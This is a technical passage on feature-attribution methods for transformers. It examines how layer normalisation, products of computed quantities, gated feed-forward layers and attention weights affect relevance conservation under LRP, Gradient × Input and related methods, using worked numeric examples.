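$$\sum_i \tilde x_i\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial \tilde x_i} = y_j\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}\right) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}\,y_j$$

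Multiplying by $\partial f/\partial y_j$ and summing over $j$, as in the homogeneity test, shows that the total relevance shrinks by this fraction, as Ali and colleagues found.

With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, about one millionth of the relevance remains. Achtibat and colleagues understate the loss for these values as 99%.

The fraction replaces the degree $k$ and is zero when $\epsilon = 0$. It would approach 1 only if the variance were far smaller than $\epsilon$, in which case the divisor would hardly change with the input.

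Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides the vector by its root mean square, $\sqrt{\epsilon + \frac1d\sum_k x_k^2}$. The same calculation applies, with the mean square in place of the variance.

### Normalising before or after the block

In a block that normalises first, $X' = X + \mathrm{Attn}(N(X))$, the skip connection bypasses the normalisation, so relevance propagated back along it is preserved. The relevance that passes back through the attention branch sums to almost zero for each token.

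In a one-block language model that predicts the word after the last token, an earlier token can affect the prediction only through attention, which receives it through $N$. Gradient × Input therefore gives that token a total score of almost zero, however strongly the prediction depends on it.

In deeper models the total is usually not zero, but it is no easier to interpret. With $\epsilon = 0$, each block's normalised branch contributes nothing to the score of the vector it reads. The total at the top of the stream is also zero, so the score of a token's embedding equals minus the combined scores of everything later blocks add at that position. If those additions support the prediction overall, the word appears to count against the prediction.

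The original transformer and BERT instead normalise after the addition, $X' = N(X + \mathrm{Attn}(X))$, so every path, including the skip connection, passes through the normalisation. At the input to each normalisation, every token's total score is close to zero.

A newer design, Peri-LN, normalises both the input and the output of each branch. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) writes the derivative of such a block as the identity matrix plus a term for the branch. The identity matrix comes from the skip connection, which still bypasses both normalisations.

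### Holding the divisor constant

Ali and colleagues repair the collapse by treating $\alpha = 1/s$ as a constant when they compute the explanation. Layer normalisation then becomes the linear map $\alpha C x$, where $C$ subtracts the mean, and the basic LRP rule applies. The constant cancels, leaving what they call the LN-rule:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\left(\delta_{ij}-\frac1d\right)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\left(\delta_{i'j}-\frac1d\right)}\,R(y_j)$$

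For the vector (3, 1), the mean is 2 and the first centred coordinate is 1. If all the relevance is on that coordinate, the first input receives 1.5 times the relevance and the second receives −0.5 times. The second share is negative because the second input raises the mean that the layer subtracts.

The code fix is a single call that detaches the divisor from the gradient, as with the secant slope of an activation function. Ordinary Gradient × Input then gives the LN-rule without explicitly dividing by the centred coordinates. In the earlier example, where (3, 4) is divided by its length and the first coordinate is the output, the scores change from 0.384 and −0.384 to 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output of 0.6.

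Ali and colleagues checked conservation on a sentiment classifier and a digit classifier by comparing the sum of the scores with the model's output. With unmodified Gradient × Input, the sums on the digit classifier were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. Detaching both the divisors and the attention weights brought the sums close to the outputs on both models. Ali and colleagues think biases in the linear layers explain the small remaining differences.

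Some methods also hold the mean fixed. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) does this for vision transformers, so that the layer acts on each coordinate separately. The fixed mean then behaves like a bias. In the (3, 1) example, the first input would score 3, the second 0 and the bias −2.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the treatment of the divisor from a Taylor expansion. They expand $\tilde x_j/s$ around zero instead of around the actual input. At zero, the second term of the derivative vanishes and the first becomes $\delta_{ij}/\sqrt\epsilon$. Output $j$ therefore depends only on input $j$, and since the function is zero at zero, there is no constant term to absorb relevance. Input $j$ receives all of it:

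$$R(\tilde x_j) = R(y_j)$$

AttnLRP also applies this rule, the identity rule, to activation functions. For RMSNorm, the rule covers everything except the learned scale, which does not affect the split.

The derivation only partly supports the rule. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the slope at zero is 1,000, but the actual ratio of output to input at a variance of 1 is about 1. The expansion therefore overestimates the output by a factor of about 1,000, and the rule works only because it uses the proportions and discards the size. The rule also ignores how each coordinate affects the others through the divisor.

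### Influence through the norm

The discarded effect matters when a component writes a large vector that the output does not read. Suppose component A writes (1, 1), component B writes (0, 6), and the logit is ten times the first coordinate after RMSNorm. The stream is (1, 7), its root mean square is $\sqrt{(1+49)/2} = 5$, and the logit is $10 \times 1/5 = 2$. Without B, the stream would be (1, 1), its root mean square 1 and the logit 10. B therefore lowers the logit by 8, although it writes nothing to the first coordinate.

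| Method | Score of A | Score of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen divisor | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Activation × gradient, divisor not frozen | 1.68 | −1.68 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | −8 | −6 |
| Average over both orders of adding A and B | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ | 15.8 | −13.8 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ | 13.9 | −11.9 | 2 |

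With the frozen divisor, the scores sum to the logit, but B's score does not reflect its suppression of the logit. The ordinary gradient's scores reflect the suppression but sum to zero. Averaging over both orders, which gives the Shapley value, meets both requirements, but the number of combinations to evaluate doubles with each extra component. Integrated gradients also meets both, but its scores depend heavily on $\epsilon$, a constant that has almost no effect on the logit, because $\epsilon$ determines the size of the gradient near the zero baseline, where it is very large.

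Another option is to report the influence of the norm separately. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) writes the output as a numerator divided by $\sigma$ and splits the ratio between two outputs into one factor for the numerator and one for $\sigma$. In the example, adding B multiplies the logit by 0.2. The numerator stays at 10, so its factor is 1, and the whole change comes from $\sigma$.

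Trained models contain components like B. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B that write mostly in directions the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. They act instead through the final normalisation, where a larger divisor shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less confident. The paper measures the share of a neuron's effect that passes through the norm as one minus the ratio of its direct effect to its total effect. For B, whose direct effect is zero, this share is 1. Freezing the divisor would make such neurons look almost irrelevant.

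Very large coordinates in the stream can have a similar role. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) set four of them to zero in a model with 340 million parameters and measured its score on two benchmarks, with the divisor either recomputed or kept at its value before the deletion:

| Benchmark | Intact | Deleted, divisor recomputed | Deleted, divisor frozen |
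|---|---|---|---|
| SWDE | 30.47% | 2.34% | 29.69% |
| FDA | 38.28% | 2.34% | 7.03% |

Almost all the damage on SWDE came from the changed divisor, but most of the damage on FDA remained when the divisor was frozen. In a larger model, freezing the divisor lowered the average score from 28.91% to 22.27%. The share of a component's influence that passes through the norm therefore depends on the model and the task, so a fixed factor cannot correct for it.

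### How large the error is

Freezing the divisor is still common. For example, *DifFRACT* (2026) freezes it to trace circuits in a diffusion transformer. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error for GPT-2 Small's attention heads on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For each head, they compared direct logit attribution, which uses the frozen divisor, with the change in the correct token's logit after subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the divisor.

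The average gap was 49% of the average size of the true change (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). This is a large error, but not all of it is due to a flaw in the attribution. Removal effects need not sum to the logit, as the −6 in the table shows, so the scores from any method that conserves relevance must differ from some of them. The measurement also covers only the final normalisation.

Layer normalisation may cause less error in other gradient-based estimates. Attribution patching uses a gradient to approximate activation patching, and researchers had blamed layer normalisation for its errors on the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts from a single task, completing a sentence with the right name. Attribution patching was no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 Small without normalisation than in a comparable version with it. Other non-linear operations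 must therefore cause most of its error, at least on this task.

Freezing the divisor gives better answers to some questions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 Small by removing the heads they back up. When the divisors were kept at their original values during the removal, the score for separating backup heads from other heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect. The backups were thus a real response to the removal rather than a by-product of rescaling.

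### Removing normalisation from a trained model

If a model has no normalisation, there is no need to freeze a divisor. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced each divisor in GPT-2 Small with a constant, the average over a few prompts. Replacing them all at once broke the model, but replacing them one at a time, with some further training after each step, worked. The best resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model that received the same extra training but kept its normalisation.

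Heimersheim concluded that freezing the divisor probably does not hide important behaviour. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it replaced the divisors with one average value, whereas the LN-rule uses each token's exact divisor and leaves the prediction unchanged. The original model may also use normalisation even if it can learn to work without it, and the 49% error that Heimersheim and his co-authors found a year later suggests that it does.

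Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered test set, removing normalisation raised the loss by about 0.03 to 0.10 compared with the best version that kept it, and longer training did not eliminate the difference. On the unfiltered set, the largest model's average loss rose from 2.44 to 130 because the model was extremely overconfident on a very small number of sequences.

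Direct logit attribution is exact in these models, since the final stream now maps linearly to the logits. But the models are more confident than the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, which measures their uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Removing the information carried by the three main confidence neurons increased the original model's loss but had no effect on the version without normalisation. An explanation that correctly gives these neurons no credit in the new model would therefore be wrong about the original.

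## Multiplying two computed quantities

When a computed quantity is multiplied by a learned weight, the weight receives no credit for the result, because it is the same for every input. In $AV$ and $QK^\top$, both factors depend on the input, so each could reasonably be credited with the result, and the product is zero if either factor is zero.

The homogeneity test showed that Gradient × Input counts the product of two computed quantities twice. Dividing by two corrects the total but doesn't determine how much of the product to attribute to each factor.

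### Four answers for 2 × 3

Suppose a network computes $y = uv$ at $u = 2$ and $v = 3$.

| Method | Score of $u$ | Score of $v$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Leave-one-out, with removal as zero | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Freezing $v$ | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Gradient × Input measures sensitivity. Raising either factor by 1% raises the output by 1%, or 0.06, which is a hundredth of that factor's score. The leave-one-out score instead measures how much the output would fall if the factor were zero. The two scores agree because, for a fixed $v$, the output is proportional to $u$, so extrapolating from the slope at $u = 2$ gives the correct output at $u = 0$.

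An equal split divides the output of 6 evenly between $u$ and $v$, which are both necessary. Freezing $v$ measures how much $u$ contributed, given that the network multiplied it by 3. $v$ is then treated like a learned weight and gets no credit. Freezing $u$ instead would give $u$ a score of 0 and $v$ a score of 6.

These scores don't depend on the sizes of the factors, so 0.01 × 600 would get the same scores. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) instead divides the relevance in proportion to the factors' absolute values, which would give 2.4 and 3.6 in the original example. The paper applies this rule after the activation functions because the values before them are unbounded.

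Comparing sizes is harder to justify when a factor has no natural scale. In a transformer, multiplying the weights that compute $v$ by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 doesn't change the network's function, but it would change the proportional scores from 2.4 and 3.6 to about 0.38 and 5.62.

### Double counting in a matrix product

Chefer and colleagues state in their first lemma that matrix multiplication does not conserve relevance in general. Their proof gives a more precise result, which is that the total exactly doubles. For $O = AV$, each output is a sum of products, $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$. If $R_{jp}$ is the relevance of $O_{jp}$, the basic rule gives the two factors

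$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R_{jp},\qquad R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R_{jp}$$

Adding up all the scores in $A$ gives

$$\sum_{j,i} R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_{j,p}\frac{\sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R_{jp} = \sum_{j,p} R_{jp}$$

The fraction equals 1 because its numerator is the definition of $O_{jp}$. The scores in $V$ have the same sum, so each matrix receives the entire relevance of the output.

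For example, suppose a token attends to two tokens with weights 0.25 and 0.75, and their values are 4 and 8. The output is 1 + 6 = 7. If its relevance is also 7, the attention weights receive 1 and 6, and the values receive another 1 and 6, for a total of 14.

According to Achtibat and colleagues, two early LRP methods for attention, by Ding and colleagues (2017) and by Voita, Sennrich and Titov, violate conservation in this way. Voita and colleagues write that every operation in an attention layer except softmax is linear, but $AV$ is linear only if one of the two matrices stays fixed.

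The normalisation that Chefer and colleagues use for skip connections removes the double counting. The proof shows that both raw totals equal the incoming total $T$, so the rescaling factor becomes

$$\mathrm{sign}(T)\,\frac{T}{|T|+|T|} = \frac12$$

The normalisation therefore halves every score, as long as $T$ is not zero. In the example, the weights and the values each receive 0.5 and 3, and the total is 7. The sign reversals that this formula causes at skip connections cannot occur here because the two totals are always equal.

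### The uniform rule

AttnLRP also splits the relevance equally, but Achtibat and colleagues derive the split from general principles. Their uniform rule gives each factor in a product of $N$ factors the same share:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\,R$$

One derivation uses Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors could be added. Achtibat and colleagues represent an absent factor by zero, so the product stays at zero until the last factor is added, and that factor is credited with the whole result. Each of the $N$ factors comes last in $1/N$ of the orders, so each is assigned $1/N$ of the result. For 2 × 3, each factor is credited with 0 in one order and 6 in the other, which averages to 3.

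A Taylor expansion leads to the same rule. At $u = 2$ and $v = 3$, the linear approximation of the product is $3u + 2v - 6$. Each variable term equals 6 at that point, and the constant is −6. Dividing the constant equally between the factors leaves 3 for each. Achtibat and colleagues prefer not to leave the constant as a separate bias because a product is zero when both of its factors are zero.

A matrix product needs one more step because each output is a sum of many products. Achtibat and colleagues first divide the relevance of $O_{jp}$ among its terms $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ with the epsilon rule, then split each term's share equally between its two factors. The combined rule for the attention weights is

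$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp}+\epsilon}$$

The rule for $V_{ip}$ is the same except that the sum runs over $j$. Achtibat and colleagues object that the normalisation used by Chefer and colleagues does not fit Deep Taylor Decomposition, but for a matrix product the two methods give identical scores apart from the small stabiliser $\epsilon$. The methods differ in how they treat other operations and turn relevance into a heatmap.

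Software can apply the equal split without any division. *MambaLRP* (2024) explains Mamba models, an alternative to transformers in which each block multiplies its main signal by a gate computed from the same input. The paper finds the same doubling of relevance and corrects it by rewriting the product as

$$y = \tfrac12\,uv + \tfrac12\,[uv]_{\text{constant}}$$

The output is unchanged, but automatic differentiation ignores the second half, so every gradient that passes through the product is half as large.

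The Shapley derivation is weak because it uses zero as the baseline, which is natural for a value vector but not for attention weights, since they always sum to one. If the baseline for attention is instead equal weight on both tokens, the earlier example starts from weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Introducing the actual values first raises the output from 0 to 6, and the actual weights then raise it to 7. In the opposite order, the weights change nothing and the values raise the output from 0 to 7. Averaged over the two orders, the weights get 0.5 and the values get 6.5, whereas the uniform rule gives 3.5 to each.

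### The order of multiplication

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the relevance each factor receives under the equal split depends on how a program groups its multiplications. For example, if a program computes $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ as $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the 4 receives 12 and the pair receives 12, which is then split into 6 for the 2 and 6 for the 3. If the program computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ instead, the 2 receives 12, and the 3 and 4 receive 6 each.

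| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Uniform rule with $N = 3$ | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The two programs compute the same function, so the rule violates implementation invariance. The equal split is equivalent to taking Gradient × Input, which gives each factor 24 in either program, and halving a factor's score once for every product between that factor and the output. In the first program, the 2 and the 3 pass through two products and the 4 passes through one. A factor's score therefore depends partly on how early the program multiplies it, which has nothing to do with its importance.

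Multiplication by learned weights doesn't cause this problem. Both $A(XW_V)$ and $(AX)W_V$ involve only one multiplication of two computed quantities. The learned matrix receives no relevance, so its position affects the result only through the stabiliser.

In linear attention, a variant without softmax, the grouping changes how relevance is divided. Computing $QK^\top V$ as $(QK^\top)V$ gives half the relevance to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. Computing it as $Q(K^\top V)$ gives half to the queries and a quarter each to the keys and values. Programmers have a good reason to switch between these orders, because with 196 tokens and 32-dimensional vectors, the first takes about 2.5 million multiplications and the second about 0.4 million.

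You et al. tested the effect with a model of this size that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They shrank the images to 14 × 14 pixels and treated each pixel as a token. The model had one layer of linear attention followed by a linear output layer, and reached 85% accuracy. They built one network for each order of multiplication and gave both the same weights, so the outputs were identical.

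For every image, they correlated the pixel scores from the two networks and also compared them with leave-one-out scores, computed by setting each pixel to zero. AttnLRP's scores had an average correlation of 0.79 between the two networks. For integrated gradients the correlation was 1.00, as it had to be, because that method depends only on the function a network computes.

A correlation of 0.79 means that the two explanations are broadly similar, though not interchangeable. More seriously, neither resembles the leave-one-out scores. AttnLRP's correlation with them was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. The order of multiplication cannot be the main reason, because integrated gradients doesn't depend on the order and its correlation with them was −0.37. You and colleagues conclude that implementation invariance alone doesn't ensure that an explanation is faithful to the model.

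The correlations with leave-one-out scores are also hard to interpret. Before computing them, You et al. rescaled each set of scores to sum to one. If the original sum is negative, rescaling reverses every sign, which can turn a positive correlation into a negative one.

The experiment provides less evidence about standard transformers, where softmax comes between the two products and prevents a program from regrouping them. You and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on this point comes from a simple arithmetic example and a small linear-attention model. They suggest that standard attention may also violate the axiom but do not demonstrate it.

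You and colleagues propose propagating relevance through larger attention blocks as single units as a possible remedy, but they did not test this on a network. For $2 \times 3 \times 4$, treating the product as one unit gives each factor a relevance of 8, whichever pair is grouped first. Earlier researchers had solved a similar problem in image networks by merging batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages from the training data, into the neighbouring convolution.

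A real attention block would need a new rule that covers its queries, keys, values and softmax together. Such a rule would only move the problem to the boundaries between blocks, because the result would still depend on the choice of where one unit ends and the next begins. This dependence disappears completely only if the whole network is one unit, as it is in integrated gradients.

### Gated feed-forward layers

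Products of computed quantities also appear in the feed-forward layers of many current language models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) lists Llama and OLMo among the models that use SwiGLU, and Gemma among those that use the similar GeGLU. Each SwiGLU neuron computes two numbers from the normalised input $x$ and multiplies them:

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU} = \mathrm{SiLU}(x_{\text{gate}})\cdot x_{\text{in}},\qquad x_{\text{gate}} = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x,\quad x_{\text{in}} = w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$$

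The neuron then multiplies the result by an output vector and adds it to the residual stream. GeGLU uses GELU in place of SiLU.

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch and colleagues write a neuron's score as the product of three numbers: the activated gate $\mathrm{SiLU}(x_{\text{gate}})$, the content $x_{\text{in}}$, and the inner product of the neuron's output vector with the target vector from the layers above. This scores the neuron as a whole, so tracing the score further back requires deciding how to divide it between the gate and the content.

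With $x_{\text{gate}} = 1$ and $x_{\text{in}} = 2$, the output is 1.46, but unmodified Gradient × Input assigns 1.46 to the content and 1.86 to the gate, for a total of 3.32. It counts the output twice, once for each factor, and inflates the gate's score further because SiLU's slope at 1 is steeper than its secant slope. The identity rule for SiLU reduces the gate's score to 1.46, and the equal split then halves both scores to 0.73.

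The choice of rule matters because the two branches can depend on different tokens. Suppose tokens a and b contribute 3 and −1 to the gate, and 1 and 2 to the content. If we leave out the activation function for simplicity, the gate is 2, the content is 3, and the neuron outputs $2 \times 3 = 6$.

| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the gate | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Freezing the content | 9 | −3 | 6 |
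| Equal split | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Gradient × Input | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Leave-one-out | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Token b is the main reason for the output when the gate is frozen, but counts against the output when the content is frozen. The equal split averages these two explanations and gives b a score of 0.5, which makes it look almost irrelevant. The first three methods would agree if both tokens contributed to the gate and the content in the same proportions.

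Researchers have divided relevance between the two factors differently in similar networks. For LSTMs, older networks that process text one word at a time and also contain gates, the LRP-all rule passes all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. *GAMER-MRIL* cites work that found this rule more suitable than two alternatives, but rejects it for gated attention because both factors contribute to the result. *MambaLRP* mentions freezing one factor as an alternative but uses the equal split.

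*Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) presents a method for finding neurons that help a model answer a particular question. In gated layers, the method could use gradients with respect to either the gate or the content. It uses the content because that identified better neurons in the paper's experiments. This is a good reason for a method that ranks neurons, but it doesn't show that the gate deserves no credit when the aim is to trace a neuron's output back to the tokens.

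How relevance is split in a gated layer also depends on how the multiplications are grouped, even without linear attention. SiLU is itself a product, $z$ times the logistic sigmoid of $z$, so a SwiGLU neuron multiplies three computed numbers. If a program multiplies $x_{\text{gate}}$ by $x_{\text{in}}$ first and then by the sigmoid, splitting relevance equally at each product gives half to the sigmoid and a quarter each to $x_{\text{gate}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$. The sigmoid's only input is $x_{\text{gate}}$, so its half also passes to the gate branch, which ends up with three-quarters. Treating the sigmoid as a constant gives each branch half, whichever multiplication comes first.

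### What a single score leaves out

All these rules assign one number to each factor, so a reader can't tell from the scores whether the network multiplied or added. The equal split gives 3 and 3 for $2 \times 3$, and it would give the same scores for the sum $3 + 3$. But setting either factor to zero would reduce the product to 0, whereas setting either term to zero would reduce the sum only to 3.

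Expanding the product around a baseline $(u', v')$ shows what is missing:

$$uv = u'v' + (u-u')\,v' + u'(v-v') + (u-u')(v-v')$$

The second term is the effect of changing $u$ alone, and the third is the effect of changing $v$ alone. The last term is the interaction, which appears only when both factors change. With a baseline of (1, 1), the four terms for $2 \times 3$ are 1, 1, 2 and 2. The output rises by 5, from 1 to 6, and 2 of that increase cannot be attributed to either factor alone.

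Shapley values and integrated gradients both split this interaction equally, which gives scores of 2 and 3. Leave-one-out counts it in full for each factor, which gives 3 and 4. With a baseline of zero, the second and third terms vanish and the whole output of 6 is interaction, so the methods disagree strongly about products and the equal split gives both factors the same score.

Attribution methods often disagree on real models too. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no feature-attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Sarpong and Commey conclude that researchers should report the assumptions behind their scores, including the baseline and the conservation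 rule. When two quantities are multiplied, researchers would need to state whether the method splits the result equally between them or holds one factor fixed.

### Scoring pairs and groups

Another option is to give the interaction a score of its own. For the gated neuron with tokens a and b, multiplying out $(3 - 1)(1 + 2)$ gives one term for each combination of a token in the gate and a token in the content:

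| | a in the content (1) | b in the content (2) |
|---|---|---|
| a in the gate (3) | 3 | 6 |
| b in the gate (−1) | −1 | −2 |

The four terms sum to the output of 6 without any rule for dividing the mixed terms between the tokens. They also explain the scores in the previous table. The equal split gives b its own term plus half of the two mixed terms, $-2 + 2.5 = 0.5$. The leave-one-out scores count the mixed terms in full for both tokens, so they sum to 11 instead of 6. The largest term, 6, comes from token a opening the gate for content from token b, which none of the single-token scores shows.

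*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle et al., 2022) introduced BiLRP, which extends LRP to models that measure the similarity of two inputs with a dot product. BiLRP scores pairs of features, one from each input. Attention has a similar structure, because each entry of $QK^\top$ is a dot product between one token's query and another token's key. Sharkey showed that bilinear layers can also be decomposed into pairwise interactions.

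Pairs are enough to explain a single product, but not a chain of products. One layer of linear attention multiplies three computed quantities, so a complete account needs triples. Stacking two such layers produces terms with nine factors. The 196 pixels in the MNIST experiment form 19,110 pairs and about 1.2 million triples, too many for anyone to read. A pairwise explanation of a deep transformer therefore has to leave out most interactions or hold some factors fixed.

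Scoring groups of features can produce a shorter explanation. You et al. cite *Sum-of-Parts*, another 2025 paper with the same first author, for a theoretical result about polynomials, which are sums of products. When the inputs are correlated, no method that scores features individually can explain polynomials faithfully. This is a reason to score groups instead. For $2 \times 3$, the group of both factors would score 6.

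Using groups requires a person or an algorithm to decide which features belong together. Groups that are too small separate features that interact. A single group containing the whole input has a perfectly accurate score, the output itself, but explains nothing.

### Additive models of attention

Many attribution methods openly or implicitly approximate the network with an additive surrogate, a simpler model that sums one fixed score for each input present. Leemann and colleagues argued in 2024 that transformers cannot represent such models, which undermines the usual interpretation of the scores.

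An attention layer that ignores word order and attends equally to all tokens outputs the average of their values. If "great" has a value of 2 and "awful" has a value of −2, a text containing only the word "great" gives 2, however many times the word is repeated. An additive model, which adds a constant to the sum of the tokens' scores, can match this only if "great" has a score of zero and the constant is 2. By the same reasoning, "awful" must have a score of zero and the constant must be −2. The constant cannot have both values, so no additive model fits this layer.

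A single prediction can still be attributed to its input words. For the text "great great awful", the output is 2/3, and freezing the attention weights at one-third gives the three words scores of 2/3, 2/3 and −2/3, which sum to the output. But these scores poorly predict how the output changes when the text is edited. Deleting "awful" raises the output to 2, an increase of 4/3, which is twice the size of the word's score. The deletion also raises the attention weights of the other two words from one-third to one-half, and freezing the weights leaves out this effect.

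## Whether to hold attention weights fixed or explain them

A token can affect an attention head in two ways. Its value vector supplies content for the head to copy, and its query or key helps determine how much the head copies from each position. Deleting "awful" from "great great awful" removes some content and shifts the word's share of the attention to the other two words. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should cover only the copied content or also the reasons for the attention weights.

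Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance of a head's output goes to the values. Achtibat and colleagues split that relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, then send the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

For a single query position, let $z_i$ be the attention logit for token $i$, which is the scaled inner product of query and key. Let $a_i$ be the attention weight after the softmax and $v_i$ the value vector, so the head outputs $y = \sum_i a_i v_i$.

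### How much Gradient × Input adds

Raising one attention logit moves weight towards that token and away from all the others. If $g$ is the gradient of the model's output $f$ with respect to $y$, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} = a_i\,(v_i - y)\cdot g$$

Under Gradient × Input, the values receive $\sum_i a_i v_i\cdot g = y\cdot g$, which is already the full relevance of $y$. The keys receive an additional $\sum_i z_i\,\partial f/\partial z_i$, because each logit is linear in its key. The query receives the same amount again, because every logit is also linear in the query. This amount is a covariance, with the attention weights as the probabilities:

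$$\sum_i z_i\,a_i\,(v_i-y)\cdot g = \mathrm{Cov}_a(z,v)\cdot g$$

The total for the head is therefore

$$R(\text{values}) + R(\text{keys}) + R(\text{query}) = R(y) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_a(z,v)\cdot g$$

Summing this over all query positions gives the conservation equation in Proposition 3.1 of Ali and colleagues. They state it for token vectors rather than values, and treat the value matrix as a separate linear layer. They also assume that the logits and the token vectors both have mean zero under the attention weights. Their proof doesn't need this assumption, because the general expressions in it, such as $\mathbb{E}[z(v-\mathbb{E}[v])]$, are already covariances.

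The covariance measures how much the output would change if attention became sharper. Multiplying all the logits by 1.01 would change the output by about 1% of the covariance. The factor of 2 appears because scaling up the keys and scaling up the query each sharpen attention. The covariance is zero when all the logits or all the values are equal, and close to zero when one token gets nearly all the attention. In those cases Gradient × Input conserves relevance across the head. Ali and colleagues expect a nonzero covariance in most heads because the same token vectors determine both the logits and the values.

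For example, suppose the logits are (2, 0), which gives weights of 0.881 and 0.119, and the values are 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.881, and this is the score to explain. The covariance between the logits and the values under these weights is 0.210.

| Method | Values | Queries and keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.881 | 0.420 | 1.301 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 |
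| AttnLRP | 0.440 | 0.105 | 0.545 |

Only the method that holds the weights constant has a total equal to the output. None of the three methods attributes any of the output to the second token's content or key, since its value and logit are both zero. Yet that token receives 12% of the attention, and removing it would raise the output from 0.881 to 1. Removing a token from attention means setting its logit to minus infinity, because a token with a logit of zero still receives weight.

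### Treating the weights as constants

With the attention weights fixed, a head is a linear layer whose weights happen to come from the current input. The basic LRP rule then applies, one coordinate at a time. Writing $A_{ji}$ for the weight that query position $j$ puts on token $i$, Ali and colleagues call the result the AH-rule, for attention head:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}\,x_i}{\sum_{i'} A_{ji'}\,x_{i'}}\,R(y_j)$$

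One can implement the rule by detaching the attention weights from the gradient, as with the divisor in layer normalisation, and running ordinary Gradient × Input. Detaching the weights also saves time, because the software no longer computes gradients through the softmax. On a dataset of film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.017 seconds per explanation for unmodified Gradient × Input, 0.014 with the weights detached and 0.012 with the divisors detached too. Later papers call the combined method CP-LRP, where CP stands for conservative propagation.

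DecompX and ALTI also hold attention weights fixed, and the LRP-all rule does the same with the gates of LSTMs. This makes an explanation simple to interpret, because each score measures how much content a token contributed, given where the heads attended.

If attention weights are held fixed, queries and keys receive no relevance. A token still receives a score if its content reaches the output by another route, but that score leaves out the token's part in setting the weights. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this makes the explanations less accurate and rules out explaining the units inside the query and key layers. For example, a researcher can't find out which coordinates of a key made a head attend to a word, because every coordinate scores zero.

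### A token that only directs attention

The omission matters most when a token's whole contribution is to direct attention. If a text contains "Harbour Lane" and later "Harbour" again, many language models will predict "Lane" next. Elhage and colleagues traced this behaviour in small transformers to induction heads. An earlier head copies information about each word to the next position, so the position of "Lane" also records that the previous word was "Harbour". At the second "Harbour", the induction head's query matches that record, and the head copies "Lane" into the prediction.

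A simplified version shows how the methods treat the three words. The head attends over ten positions. Its logit is 4 at "Lane", where the previous word matches, and 0 at the other nine. The value at "Lane" adds 5 to the output score per unit of attention, and the other values add nothing. Assume that a fixed linear step passes each previous word to the next position, so the first "Harbour" receives all of the score assigned to the key at "Lane".

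The matching position gets a weight of 0.858, and the head contributes 4.29. If a different word replaced either "Harbour", there would be no match, so the weight would fall to 0.1 and the contribution to 0.5. The table shows the scores at this match strength and at a much stronger one.

| Match logit | Method | "Lane" | First "Harbour" | Second "Harbour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Weights held constant | 4.29 | 0 | 0 |
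| 4 | AttnLRP | 2.15 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | Fall when another word replaces it | 4.29 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| 12 | Weights held constant | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
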